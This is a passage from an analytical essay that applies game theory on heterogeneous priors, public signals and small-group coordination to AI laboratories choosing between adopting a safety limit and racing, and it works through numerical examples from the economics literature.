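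Economists had already studied the case where people differ in their payoffs. *Ruling out multiplicity and indeterminacy* (Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann, 2000) models newborn workers who choose for life between agriculture and manufacturing. Agriculture pays everyone the same, while a worker in manufacturing produces more when more people work there. Workers differ in their skill at manufacturing. If they are nearly alike, expecting others to enter manufacturing can lead workers to enter, and expecting others to stay out can lead them to stay out, so either expectation can prove correct. When the differences are large enough, some workers choose manufacturing even if it is empty and others avoid it even if it is full. The remaining workers, whose choices depend on what they expect others to do, are then too few to sustain more than one equilibrium.

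Herrendorf and colleagues avoid the problem of the two camps by defining an increase in heterogeneity as stretching one distribution around a fixed point while keeping its shape. Stretching lowers the whole density curve in the same proportion, so the peak eventually falls far enough. Kuhle does the same to a normal distribution by increasing σ_μ. But real changes of opinion need not follow this pattern. If moderate developers gather around two rival positions, the standard deviation and the density around each position both rise.

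Morris and Shin, in *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games*, place several such results in one framework. They treat games with private information, games played between neighbours and games played between randomly matched opponents as special cases of one class, and explain uniqueness in all of them through heterogeneity among the players. The similarity between differing opinions and differing payoffs therefore extends beyond the developers' game. The cases differ in how much heterogeneity they need. Tiny differences are enough when each player's type gives new information about the others' types, as a private signal of θ does. Otherwise, the differences must be large.

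A serious objection to applying any of this to AI is that the players have only two actions. Ciccone and Costain show that the effect of heterogeneity depends heavily on this assumption. With two actions, a player is either at its tipping point or does not respond at all, and making the players more different leaves fewer at the tipping point. If each player can instead choose any amount, and nobody is at the maximum or minimum, everyone responds a little to everyone else. Greater differences between players can then strengthen or weaken the feedback, depending on how responsiveness varies across types. In one of their examples, workers choose how many hours to spend in manufacturing, and a wider spread of skill strengthens the feedback at every point.

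Developers choose amounts, such as how much computing power to use, how long to test a model and how soon to release it. If the safety limit is a single line that a firm either crosses or respects, a model with two actions describes the choice fairly well. If the limit is a general slowdown that each firm can follow to a different degree, disagreement might just as well create several equilibria as remove them.

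The assumption that holding becomes more attractive as more rivals hold may matter less than it seems. Mason and Valentinyi (2003), in *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information*, found that when players can't see each other's types, enough heterogeneity among those types produces a unique equilibrium even without that assumption. But their result is about hidden types, not openly declared opinions.

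Differences in opinion are also not entirely like differences in payoffs. Developers with different stakes can each be right about their own interests, and a result in which half hold and half race may suit them all fairly well. But when developers disagree about a fact, most of them are wrong. Suppose the true θ is 0.9 and half of the developers race because their priors are low. Each racer gives up a gain of 0.4 that it would have had by holding, and would regret its choice if it learned the truth.

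Developers can also learn at least part of the truth about the danger, but that evidence gives a firm with little market share no reason to feel that it has more to lose. With prior precision α_p = 4 and test precision α_x = 1, two developers whose priors are 0.5 apart will have estimates 0.4 apart, on average, after each has run its own tests. If each test were as precise as the prior, the gap would be 0.25. Better evidence can therefore reduce the dispersion that guarantees a single outcome, and whether private evidence makes up for that loss depends on who else can see it.

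## Evaluations and actions that everyone can see

When a laboratory publishes the result of a test for dangerous capabilities, each developer learns the result and knows that its rivals can see it too. This knowledge helps developers coordinate, so public evidence can bring back the multiple equilibria that private evidence removes. The capability measures that developers published in 2026 are public evidence of this kind.

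### What a public signal reveals about rivals

Metz (2003), in *Private and Public Information in Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, gives each speculator a private signal and a figure published by the central bank, and assumes a flat prior. In the developers' version, the published figure z is an estimate of k, the share of developers that must adopt the limit. The equilibrium is unique if

α_x > α_z² / (2π).

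This is the earlier condition on the common prior, with the precision of the public signal replacing the precision of the prior. Metz points out that players learn from a public signal about both the fundamentals and what the others observe. A developer can therefore use it, like a confident common prior, to infer how its own evidence ranks among its rivals'.

Improving private and public evidence together can therefore make the equilibrium indeterminate. With private precision α_x = 1 and public precision α_z = 2, the equilibrium is unique, because uniqueness requires a private precision of at least 0.64. If both precisions double, the requirement rises to 2.55 but private precision is only 2, so several equilibria become possible.

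Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, found how fast public evidence must improve for this to happen. As the public and private signals both become perfect, the equilibria approach those of the game with common knowledge if the variance of the public signal falls at more than half the rate of the private variance. For example, if the private variance falls to a hundredth of its original value, the public variance must fall to less than a tenth.

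The same condition determines whether common p-belief approaches common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p that everyone does so, and so on. Hellwig concluded in an earlier discussion paper, *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium* (2000), that Morris and Shin's criticism of multiple equilibria was not robust to valuable public information.

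Metz shows that, where the equilibrium is unique, the effect of more precise evidence depends on whether the public news is good or bad. Suppose adopting costs 0.5, the precision of private evidence is α_x = 4, that of public evidence is α_z = 2, and the published figure is encouraging, at z = 0.3. By Metz's equation, the limit then takes hold if it needs less than 63 per cent of developers. Raising the public precision to 4 increases this cutoff to 87 per cent, because each developer relies more on the good news and expects its rivals to do the same. Raising the private precision to 16 instead lowers it to 55 per cent, because developers pay less attention to z. If the news is discouraging, at z = 0.7, the cutoff starts at 37 per cent, and more precise public evidence lowers it to 13 per cent, while more precise private evidence raises it to 45 per cent. A more reliable public evaluation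 therefore makes the limit more likely to take hold only if its result is encouraging.

### When better private evidence becomes better public evidence

These comparisons change the precision of private evidence while the precision of public evidence stays fixed. Angeletos and Werning argue in *Crises and Prices* (2006) that the two usually move together, because prices and news reports draw on what individuals know. In their main model, players first trade an asset whose payoff equals the fundamental, then decide whether to attack.

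A trader with signal x buys (α_x/γ)(x − p) units at price p, where γ measures aversion to risk. Across many traders the signal errors cancel out, so total demand is (α_x/γ)(k − p). Supply is random, with standard deviation σ_s. Setting demand equal to supply gives a price that equals k plus an error with standard deviation γσ_s/α_x. The price is therefore a public signal with precision

α_z = α_x² / (γσ_s)².

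Traders with better evidence trade more boldly on it, so the price follows k more closely. Doubling the private precision quadruples the precision of the price. But the equilibrium stays unique only if public precision grows no faster than the square root of private precision, so several equilibria are possible whenever private evidence is precise enough or the supply noise is small enough.

The table compares a price with a published result of fixed precision, assuming a flat prior and γσ_s = 1. The equilibrium is unique if √α_x/α_z is at least 0.399.

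| Private precision α_x | √α_x/α_z with a published result of precision 4 | √α_x/α_z with a price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 (several equilibria) | 1.00 (unique) |
| 2 | 0.35 (several) | 0.35 (several) |
| 4 | 0.50 (unique) | 0.13 (several) |
| 9 | 0.75 (unique) | 0.04 (several) |

Angeletos and Werning also describe a simpler case that is closer to laboratories publishing their results. N randomly chosen players appear on a "talk show" and broadcast their signals to everyone, which makes the public precision N times the private precision, α_x. If α_x = 1, the equilibrium is unique when two players broadcast, but not when three do. If each signal is four times as precise, the equilibrium is not unique even when only two broadcast.

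Even when the equilibrium is unique, more precise private evidence can make the outcome harder to predict. In the market model with γσ_s = 1 and an adoption cost of 0.5, the limit takes hold if k is below a critical value that depends on the random supply of the asset. At a private precision of 0.25, a supply shock of one standard deviation in either direction moves this value from 0.50 to 0.31 or 0.69. At a private precision of 1, the same shock moves it to 0.16 or 0.84. A forecaster who knew k exactly, but not the supply shock, would therefore make more mistakes when developers were better informed. With a public signal of fixed precision, the forecaster would make fewer mistakes, because better-informed developers give less weight to the signal and are therefore less affected by its error.

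The result depends on how the market gathers information. If the asset's payout also varies for reasons unrelated to k, the price can reveal k only up to a certain precision. Several equilibria may then exist when private evidence is moderately precise, but the equilibrium becomes unique again when private evidence is extremely precise. Uniqueness does not return if the payout depends on what developers do, as it would in a prediction market on whether the limit will succeed. The price itself can then have several equilibrium values. Developers who see a high price expect the limit to succeed, so they adopt it, and the payout justifies the high price.

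Public evidence also coordinates people less well when it covers only part of what they know. Morris and Shin (2005) found that when private signals have several dimensions, a one-dimensional public signal usually does not create approximate common knowledge, although a price can reveal enough as noise disappears. A single capability score might therefore do little to coordinate developers whose private evidence concerns both deliberate misuse and loss of control.

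### How public evidence dilutes disagreement

Kuhle calls differing priors a "robust anchor" for a unique equilibrium, unlike differences in private information. The contrast rests on Angeletos and Werning's finding that more precise private evidence favours a single equilibrium in one setting and several in another. Kuhle claims that greater prior dispersion favours a single equilibrium in all settings, and he tests this by adding three kinds of public signal to his game.

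The first is a published result z with a fixed precision. Each developer now averages its prior, its own test and z, and the equilibrium is unique if

√[α_x/(α_p + α_z)² + σ_μ²/(1 + α_z/α_p)²] ≥ 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The public signal divides the effect of σ_μ by 1 + α_z/α_p and reduces the private-evidence term in the same proportion, so the whole left side is divided by that number. In the running example, with α_p = 4, α_x = 1 and σ_μ = 0.32, the left side was 0.406 without the signal, just above the bound. A published result as precise as each developer's prior (α_z = 4) halves it to about 0.20, which is below the bound. The dispersion σ_μ would have to rise from 0.32 to about 0.76 to restore uniqueness.

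Publication brings back a large indeterminacy. Suppose the mean prior and the published result, z, are both 0.5, and adopting costs 0.5. Before publication, the limit took hold if it needed less than half of the developers. Afterwards, it takes hold in one equilibrium even if it needs 99 per cent of them, and fails in another even if it needs only 1 per cent. With the same mean prior, a more extreme result still leaves only one equilibrium if z is below about 0.22 or above about 0.78.

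The dilution is easier to see in the version of Hold and Race without private tests. With a mean prior of 0.5 and a dispersion of 0.5, half of the developers held in the only equilibrium. Suppose each prior has a precision of 4 and someone publishes an evaluation with z = 0.5 and α_z = 4. The evaluation matches the average prior, but it still moves every developer's estimate halfway towards 0.5, so the standard deviation of their estimates falls to 0.25. There are now three equilibria, in which 97, 50 and 3 per cent of developers hold. An evaluation slightly more than a quarter as precise as each prior would also have allowed several equilibria.

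Developers' confidence in their own priors can favour a unique equilibrium once there is public evidence, although it always worked against one without such evidence. More confident developers give less weight to the public evidence z, so their estimates stay further apart. Kuhle shows that this effect prevails if σ_μ² exceeds α_x/(α_pα_z). With σ_μ = 0.5, α_x = 1 and α_z = 4, increasing α_p from 4 to 16 raises the left side of the uniqueness condition from 0.28 to 0.40, just enough for a unique equilibrium.

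### Prices and visible choices when priors differ

Kuhle's second public signal is the market price. The uniqueness condition is the same, except that α_z is now α_x²/(γσ_s)². Disagreement does not blur the price, because traders know the average prior and can allow for it. But as private evidence improves, the price becomes so precise that developers pay little attention to their priors. With α_p = 4 and γσ_s = 1, the dispersion needed to guarantee a unique equilibrium changes as follows:

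| Private precision α_x | Dispersion needed without public evidence | Dispersion needed with a price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 4 | None | 1.93 |
| 10 | None | 10.3 |

The last figure, a dispersion of 10 for very well-informed developers, is implausible as a description of real opinions. The critical share k matters only between 0 and 1, so a dispersion that large would leave almost every developer certain either that the limit will succeed or that it will fail.

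The third signal is a noisy count of how many players are attacking or, for AI, how many developers are adopting the limit. Angeletos and Werning studied this case with a flat prior and found several equilibria when either the private signals or the count had little noise. They concede that having players react to choices made at the same moment conflicts with standard game theory, but they found similar results when some players move early and the rest see a noisy report of their choices.

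A count of adopters can allow several outcomes in two ways. Developers who see a given count may have more than one cutoff that is consistent with it. Or each count may lead to only one cutoff, but more than one count may be self-fulfilling, because more developers adopt when they see a high count and fewer when they see a low one.

Kuhle finds that the count reveals k with precision

α_z = α_x² / [σ_a²(α_x + α_p²σ_μ²)],

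where σ_a is the standard deviation of the noise in the count. Disagreement makes the count less informative because adoption then depends more on opinions and less on evidence. The cutoff for each count is unique if

[(α_x + α_z)/α_x] · √(α_x/α_p² + σ_μ²) ≥ 0.399.

Here a sufficiently precise count guarantees a unique cutoff, whereas a precise published result has the opposite effect. But a precise count also makes several self-fulfilling counts possible. To rule those out, the inequality for a published result must also hold with this new value of α_z. Kuhle's printed version of that second condition omits the square on 1 + α_z/α_p, although the derivative in his appendix implies that the term should be squared.

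The missing square can change whether the equilibrium is unique. With α_p = 4, α_x = 1, σ_a = 0.25 and σ_μ = 0.55, the printed formula gives 0.45, which would mean a unique equilibrium. The corrected formula gives 0.36, which means the equilibrium is not unique. Uniqueness would require a dispersion of about 0.59.

Kuhle notes that at intermediate values, more disagreement can work against a unique cutoff because it blurs the count. For example, with α_x = 1, α_p = 15 and σ_a = 0.4, the cutoff for each count is unique when everyone shares a prior, but several cutoffs are possible when the dispersion is between about 0.06 and 0.30. The corrected formula makes this exception less important. Its condition becomes easier to satisfy as dispersion rises, and whenever it holds, so does the condition for a unique cutoff. In this example, the overall outcome is indeterminate at every dispersion below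 about 0.40 and determinate above it, so adding disagreement never eliminates a unique outcome.

The next table shows how an increase in each quantity affects the overall guarantee of a single equilibrium.

| Increase in | No public evidence | Published result | Market price | Count of adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior dispersion σ_μ | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Private precision α_x | Helps | Helps | Eventually hurts | Eventually hurts |
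| Prior precision α_p | Hurts | Either | Either | Either |

Prior dispersion is the only one of these quantities that always has the same effect. In that sense "robust" is a fair description, but it is misleading if it suggests that a given amount of disagreement will always be enough to ensure a single equilibrium. Kuhle's guarantee applies when disagreement grows without limit while the quality of the evidence, or the noise in the price or count, stays fixed. If disagreement is fixed and published results keep improving, several equilibria eventually return. Even with σ_μ = 1, two and a half times his original bound, a published result with a precision above about 6.3 is enough to bring them back when α_p = 4 and α_x = 1.

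### Evaluations of disputed quality

Kuhle's developers disagree about k but agree on how precise the published result is. Real developers might also doubt whether a test measures danger at all. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2024) studies players who do not know how reliable their signals are. Its main example has the same payoffs as Hold and Race. Each player knows only a range for the signals' precision, and judges each action by the precision in that range that makes it look worst.

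This caution favours Race, because its payoff is zero whatever the test's precision. A developer worries that the test is worthless if its signal is encouraging, and that the test is accurate if the signal is discouraging. Each developer must also consider how the same test may have misled its rivals.

Ui illustrates the effect with a project that can succeed only if conditions are good and more than two thirds of the players join. Conditions are good with probability one half. A player who joins gains 2 if the project succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. If the players have no evidence about conditions, everyone joining and nobody joining are both equilibria. If each player instead has a private test that is right with some unknown probability between one half and one, the only equilibrium is that nobody joins. A player with a bad result fears that the test is perfect and stays out. A player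 with a good result fears that the test is no better than a coin toss, in which case half of the others have bad results and will stay out. Too few players would then join for the project to succeed, so this player stays out too.

Tests of disputed quality therefore affect developers differently from tests that everyone knows to be poor. Suppose the shared prior for θ has mean 0.6 and precision 2. If everyone knows that the tests have a precision of 2, Ui's equations give an equilibrium in which developers hold when their signal is above 0.23. If everyone knows that the precision is only 1, developers rely more on the favourable prior and hold when their signal is above −0.29. But if the precision could be anything from 1 to 4, they hold only when their signal is above 0.38.

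Wide enough ambiguity about the tests' precision also guarantees a unique equilibrium if the prior mean is below 1/2. With a prior mean of 0.4, a prior precision of 2 and tests that everyone knows to have a precision of 0.1, there are three equilibria. If the tests' precision could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, there is only one. In that equilibrium, a developer holds only if its signal is above about 12,000, so in practice everyone races.

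These results concern doubts about private signals, so they apply better when developers have each run their own version of a test than when they all see a single published score. A cautious developer might treat a disputed public score the same way, trusting it when it is evidence against restraint and doubting it when it is evidence for restraint, but Ui does not prove this.

Whether ambiguity makes a crisis more or less likely also depends on which action has a fixed payoff. In a currency attack, speculators who stay out earn a fixed amount, so ambiguity makes an attack less likely. Ui applies this to Thailand, whose central bank hid its loss of reserves before the 1997 crisis, and infers that the baht would have fallen much earlier if the bank had disclosed the loss. When creditors decide whether to renew a loan, refusing has the fixed payoff, so ambiguity makes a crisis more likely.

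In the standard analysis, setting the payoff from racing to zero doesn't affect the result, because only the difference between the two payoffs matters. Under ambiguity it is a substantive assumption, and it is doubtful for AI because a developer that races is also exposed to the danger. If stopping had more predictable consequences than racing, the same caution would favour Hold.

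## A handful of laboratories

Kuhle's bound applies to a group so large that no single member can affect the total. Only a few laboratories build the most advanced AI systems, and in a group that small, the standard deviation of the priors is a poor guide to how many outcomes are possible.

Suppose there are five laboratories, all five know one another's priors about θ, and no further evidence arrives. Laboratory i gains

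μ_i + (share of the other four that hold) − 1

from holding, so each rival that holds adds 0.25. Four sets of priors lead to very different results:

| Priors | Mean | Standard deviation | How many hold in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Five, none, or a split |
| 1.1, 0.8, 0.55, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | Five |
| −0.1, 0.2, 0.45, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.35 | None |
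| 1.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | Four or one |

The first group disagrees the most. Its standard deviation is above 0.399, which would guarantee a single outcome in a large, normally distributed crowd, but this small group can still have more than one. All five laboratories could hold, since even the least worried gains 0.02 by holding when the others do, or all five could race, since the most worried would lose 0.02 by holding alone. A split is also possible, with the two worried laboratories holding, the two unworried ones racing, and the one in the middle indifferent.

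In the second group, the laboratory at 1.1 holds whatever the others do. The one at 0.8 can then count on one rival and gains at least 0.8 + 0.25 − 1, or 0.05, so it holds too. Two holding rivals are enough for the laboratory at 0.55, and three are enough for the one at 0.3. The last gains 0.1 by joining the other four. The third group is the mirror image of the second. The laboratory at −0.1 races whatever the others do, so the one at 0.2 can expect at most three rivals to hold and would lose at least 0.05 by holding. The other three then race in turn, including the laboratory at 0.9, which values restraint at only slightly less than would justify holding alone.

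The fourth group has one committed laboratory at each end, and the two offset each other. Each of the three moderates gains between 0.15 and 0.35 by holding if the other two also hold, and loses between 0.15 and 0.35 by holding if they race.

A general test covers all four cases. Everyone must hold if the priors, ranked from the most worried laboratory to the least, exceed 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 respectively. Everyone must race if the priors, ranked from the least worried laboratory to the most, are below 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 respectively. Either chain can start only if some laboratory is in a dominance region. If all five priors lie strictly between 0 and 1, everyone holding and everyone racing are both equilibria, no matter how far apart the priors are.

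The tails of a normal distribution always reach into both dominance regions, so Kuhle's crowd includes committed developers by assumption. With five laboratories, at least one must actually be willing to stop alone. If none is, they could still all race, as in the standard argument, and a chain reaction can settle the outcome only in favour of a race.

### Gaps in the chain

A committed laboratory can start a chain that may not reach every other laboratory. If the middle prior in the second group falls from 0.55 to 0.45, two holding rivals are no longer enough to make that laboratory hold. There are then two equilibria, one in which all five laboratories hold and one in which only the first two do. This change lowers the mean by only 0.02 and barely affects the standard deviation.

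The same kind of gap stopped the riot in Granovetter's crowd of 100. A little unpredictability can bridge it, as Macy and Evtushenko found for threshold models generally. If the laboratory at 0.45 held by mistake, the two less worried laboratories would follow, and the first would then have no reason to stop holding.

Small groups are also more likely to have such gaps. Granovetter imagined a city whose residents have evenly spread thresholds, so that everyone in a crowd that mirrored the city exactly would riot. But if 100 people gather at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody is willing to start. About half of all such crowds would have one rioter or none. Two cities with the same population could therefore have very different histories of rioting through chance alone.

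In a large crowd whose priors have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, only one outcome is possible. But if five laboratories are drawn at random from that crowd, there is about a 15 per cent chance that all five have priors between 0 and 1. In that case, they could all hold or all race.

The outcome also depends on how much weight each laboratory gives to particular rivals. When Granovetter let people give more weight to their friends, simulations showed that the full riot was unstable under almost any pattern of friendship. Suppose the laboratory at 0.8 in the second group gives its closest competitor, the one at 0.1, triple weight when judging how many rivals are holding. The first laboratory's restraint then adds only one sixth to the weighted share of rivals holding. That is too little to make the laboratory at 0.8 hold, so the chain no longer forces any other laboratory to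 hold.

Granovetter's model starts with nobody taking part and adds people as they join, so it reaches only one equilibrium. Thomas Schelling, who worked on a similar model at about the same time, looked for static equilibria, and according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* his main finding was that there may be several. In the first group, laboratories that all start out racing will keep racing, although restraint by all would also be stable.

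If nobody has joined at the start, a small increase in disagreement can abruptly change how many eventually do. Granovetter considered 100 people with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25 per cent, which corresponds to a mean prior of 0.75 for developers. As the standard deviation rises to about 12 percentage points, the number who join climbs slowly to six. Just beyond that point it jumps to nearly 100, then falls gradually towards 50 as disagreement widens further. A moderate amount of disagreement could therefore lead a worried but racing industry to adopt restraint without changing its average opinion, and more disagreement could then weaken that restraint.

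### When each laboratory knows only its own prior

Suppose instead that two laboratories draw their priors independently from a distribution F. Both know F, but each sees only its own prior. If a rival holds whenever its prior is above a cutoff μ*, it holds with probability 1 − F(μ*), so the cutoff again solves μ* = F(μ*), as in a large crowd with public priors. The same cutoff applies with five laboratories, because the expected share of rivals that hold is the same.

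A diffuse F, with a density below 1 everywhere, therefore leaves a single plan even for a handful of laboratories, because secrecy has the same effect as large numbers. A laboratory that doesn't know its rivals' priors can't condition its choice on them, so it responds to the whole distribution they might have been drawn from. But a single plan doesn't make the result predictable. If F is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, each laboratory holds when its prior is above 0.5, and the chance that all five hold is about 3 per cent.

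In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) studied this structure as a conflict between two countries. Each country knows its own hostility h but not its rival's. Its gain from acting aggressively is h + (d − c) × (chance that the rival is aggressive), where d is its loss from meeting aggression peacefully and c is its loss from meeting aggression with aggression. Setting h = −μ and d − c = 1 gives the developers' game, with Race as the aggressive action.

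When the hostility levels are independent, their condition for a unique equilibrium is that the density of types stays below 1/(d − c), which is 1 for the developers. If one laboratory raises its cutoff by 0.1, the other's best cutoff rises by 0.1 times the density of priors at that point. When the density is below 1, each reaction is smaller than the change that prompted it, so there can be only one pair of cutoffs at which each laboratory's cutoff is the best reply to the other's.

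For priors spread evenly over a range, the condition means that the range must be longer than 1, so some priors must fall in a dominance region. Baliga and Sjöström show that the result depends on which one:

- If priors are spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.95, a laboratory might be determined to race but never to hold. Every laboratory then races, even one with a prior of 0.95.
- If priors are spread evenly from 0.05 to 1.1, a laboratory might be determined to hold but never to race. Every laboratory then holds, even one with a prior of 0.05.

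In the first case, the chance that a given rival is determined to race is less than 10 per cent, and the average laboratory is nearly undecided. The only possible outcome is a race.

Reputations can have a perverse effect in this game. Suppose everyone knows that one laboratory's prior lies between −0.5 and 1.5, while the other's lies between −0.7 and 1.3. The first tends to be more worried about the danger, but it also has more reason to fear that its rival will race. It therefore races if its prior is below 0.63, while the other races only if its prior is below 0.57. If both turn out to have a prior of 0.6, the laboratory with the more cautious reputation races and the other holds.

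Real priors are probably correlated, since researchers at different laboratories read the same papers and often trained together. Baliga and Sjöström find that correlation makes multiple equilibria more likely by concentrating a laboratory's beliefs about its rival, but also less likely by making a more worried laboratory expect a more worried rival.

For jointly normal priors, the second effect is always stronger. With correlation ρ, their condition becomes σ_μ > 0.399 × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)). The dispersion needed falls from 0.40 with no correlation to 0.23 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.13 at ρ = 0.8. As ρ approaches 1, a tiny amount of private disagreement is enough to meet the condition, as in a standard global game.

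If rivals instead see each other's restraint as a chance to pull ahead, correlation unambiguously works against a single outcome.

### The spiral of distrust

An earlier model, in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), shows how a very small chance of facing a determined rival can make an arms race certain. Two countries each decide whether to build new weapons. Building costs a country c, which only it knows. A country that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses d, which is more than any possible c. A country that builds alone gains a small advantage g, so only countries with c below g would build against an unarmed rival.

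Suppose a country's cost of building, c, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, d is 2 and g is 0.01. Only the 1 per cent of countries with costs below 0.01 are then determined to build. But a country with a cost slightly above 0.01 might face one of them, and the loss from being caught unarmed is large, so it builds too. This raises the share that must build to about 3 per cent, which gives more countries reason to build, and the share rises to 7, 15, 31, 62 and then 100 per cent.

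The spiral reaches every type if F(c)·d ≥ c for every possible cost c, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. It means that at each stage, the share of countries already expected to build is large enough to frighten the next ones into building. The condition fails if low-cost types are rare enough, or if each country knows fairly precisely what building costs its rival. In either case, when g is small, there is also an equilibrium in which some types stay unarmed.

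No country in this game would stay unarmed against a rival that builds weapons, so nothing offsets the pressure to arm. The game therefore resembles an AI industry in which a few laboratories might race whatever the others do, but none would stop alone.

### What happens when leaders announce their estimates

The heads of some AI companies state publicly how likely they think a catastrophe is. If rivals believe them, private priors become public, and the number of possible outcomes can change. For example, two laboratories whose priors come from the range between −0.1 and 0.95 are certain to race if they keep those priors secret. If they reveal priors of 0.5 and 0.6, it becomes an equilibrium for both to hold, although both may still race.

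A credible announcement of one laboratory's prior would be enough. If everyone knows that the first laboratory's prior is 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which that laboratory holds, and its rival also holds unless the rival's prior is below 0. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about their spiral, which requires distrust on both sides and so cannot start if everyone knows one country's preferences.

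Openness can also do harm. With priors between 0.05 and 1.1, both laboratories were certain to hold while their priors were secret. Revealing the same two priors, 0.5 and 0.6, would make a race possible.

Rivals may not believe an announcement, however, because every laboratory wants the others to hold whatever it plans to do itself. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a round of costless messages before the countries choose. If tough countries simply said "Hawk" and the others said "Dove", tough countries would start saying "Dove" to keep their rivals unarmed, and the messages would prevent nothing. But they find another equilibrium, in which talk does carry information:

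- Countries with very low costs of building say "Dove" and then build if the rival also said "Dove".
- Countries with somewhat higher costs say "Hawk".
- All the rest say "Dove" and stay unarmed if the rival said the same.

Two hawks stay unarmed, since each has revealed that it is not determined to build. If the messages differ, both countries build. The middle group accepts a higher risk of an arms race in order to know what its rival will do. With the numbers above, the three groups make up about 7, 11 and 81 per cent of countries, and the chance that neither builds rises from zero to 68 per cent. With g at 0.001, that chance rises to 88 per cent.

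In this equilibrium, the most aggressive countries sound exactly like the most peaceful ones. Baliga and Sjöström compare the aggressive countries to Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 without intending to respect it, and contrast this with Ronald Reagan's hawkish language before his successful arms-control talks. An alarming risk estimate from a laboratory's leader might likewise come from a firm that intends to hold back or from one that wants its rivals to hold back. Talk makes a safer outcome possible, but because the countries can ignore the messages, there is still also an equilibrium in which an arms race is certain.

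### One large laboratory

A large laboratory can influence the rest by acting. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) adds one large trader, such as the financier George Soros, to a crowd of small speculators who might attack a currency. All the traders start from the same flat prior and receive private signals. In the AI version, one developer controls a share λ of the industry, and the limit takes hold if the share adopting it reaches k.

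The equilibrium is unique when everyone chooses at the same time. When signals are very precise, its critical value depends on how good the large developer's evidence is relative to the others'. The table gives the highest k at which the limit takes hold if adopting costs 0.4 and the large developer has 30 per cent of the industry. Without a large developer, this value would be 0.60.

| | Large developer much better informed | Large developer much worse informed |
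|---|---|---|
| All choose at the same time | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Large developer visibly adopts first | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Large developer visibly declines first | 0.00 | 0.42 |

A large developer with poor evidence makes no difference here if it acts at the same time as the others. If it acts first, it has influence even with poor evidence, because the others no longer have to guess its choice. If its evidence is far better than theirs, they follow it regardless of their own evidence, whatever its size, and its refusal influences them as much as its support.

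Corsetti and colleagues caution that their result requires the large trader to profit from a successful attack. A trader with large holdings in the threatened currency might prefer no attack, and its presence would make an attack less likely. Similarly, a leading laboratory with the most to lose from a limit could discourage others from adopting it.

Openly different priors should also weaken a leader's influence. The small traders follow the large trader because they treat its choice as evidence. Developers would learn less from a leader's choice if they thought the leader adopted the limit mainly because it had always been more pessimistic. They would still know that it had adopted the limit, so its effect would probably be closer to the right-hand column.

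Among five laboratories, a visible first commitment can also settle the choice for the moderates in the fourth group, whose priors were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If the laboratory at 0.5 commits first, the one at 0.6 can count on two rivals to hold and joins, and then the one at 0.4 joins too. If the laboratory at 0.6 commits first instead, the one at 0.5 is left exactly indifferent, so the moderate most willing to commit is not necessarily the most useful one to go first.

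### Whose incentives count most

Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, reach a related conclusion about subsidies. In their model, a project succeeds if enough of a large population invests, and groups differ in their weight in the total, their cost c of investing and their benefit b from investing if the project succeeds. When private signals are nearly perfect, a safety limit with the same payoffs takes hold if the share it needs is below

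k* = 1 − Σ (group's share of total weight) × c/b.

Suppose two groups have equal size and weight, and adopting costs each member 0.5. If the limit takes hold, adopters in the first group gain 1 and adopters in the second gain 2. The critical share k* is then 0.625. Paying each member of the first group 0.2 to adopt raises k* to 0.725, while paying each member of the second group the same amount raises it only to 0.675.

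The money has more effect in the first group because its members respond less to other people's choices. The second group will follow once it expects more adoption, so a planner can influence it indirectly. Sákovics and Steiner give the example of shopping malls, which offer large rent discounts to department stores. These stores bring customers to the smaller shops but depend little on those shops.

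In the formula, b is the extra benefit a developer gets from adopting the limit itself, so it is small for a developer that would be almost as well protected if it left adoption to others. A planner should therefore pay likely free riders before equally important developers with more to gain from taking part. The value of paying a developer doesn't depend on how close it already is to adopting or on the quality of its evidence. The result about evidence differs from that of Corsetti and colleagues because every player here is individually small.

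The total a planner must pay and its division among developers depend on whether they are uncertain about θ. Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, contrasts two ways of guaranteeing cooperation. When everyone knows the payoffs, the planner must pay at least one player enough to make cooperation its dominant strategy, then pay the others just enough to follow in turn. If θ is 0.4 for five identical laboratories, the planner pays one slightly over 0.6, another 0.35 and a third 0.1, or about 1.05 in total.

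When each laboratory instead sees θ with a small private error, paying each one 0.1 lowers the common cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4, at a total cost of 0.5. These payments do not make holding the dominant choice for any laboratory, but each can expect them to influence its rivals too. Heijmans recommends paying identical players equally, whereas Sákovics and Steiner pay some groups in full and others nothing. Heijmans attributes the difference to his planner not knowing which outcome is best when it sets the payments.

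Laboratories with public priors and no private evidence are in the first situation, so a planner would have to build the chain one laboratory at a time. Disagreement can reduce the amount needed to do this. If all five laboratories had a prior of 0.5, guaranteeing restraint would take about 0.75. In the first group, whose priors also average 0.5, it would take about 0.02 for the most worried laboratory, 0.20 for the one with a prior of 0.05, and a token amount for the one in the middle.

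## Developers who disagree about one another

Laboratories can agree almost exactly on the value of restraint and still suspect each other of taking the evidence less seriously. Izmalkov and Yildiz (2010) showed in *Investor Sentiments* that such suspicions can determine the outcome of a coordination game even when there is hardly any uncertainty about the underlying payoffs.

### Which laboratory has the more alarming evidence

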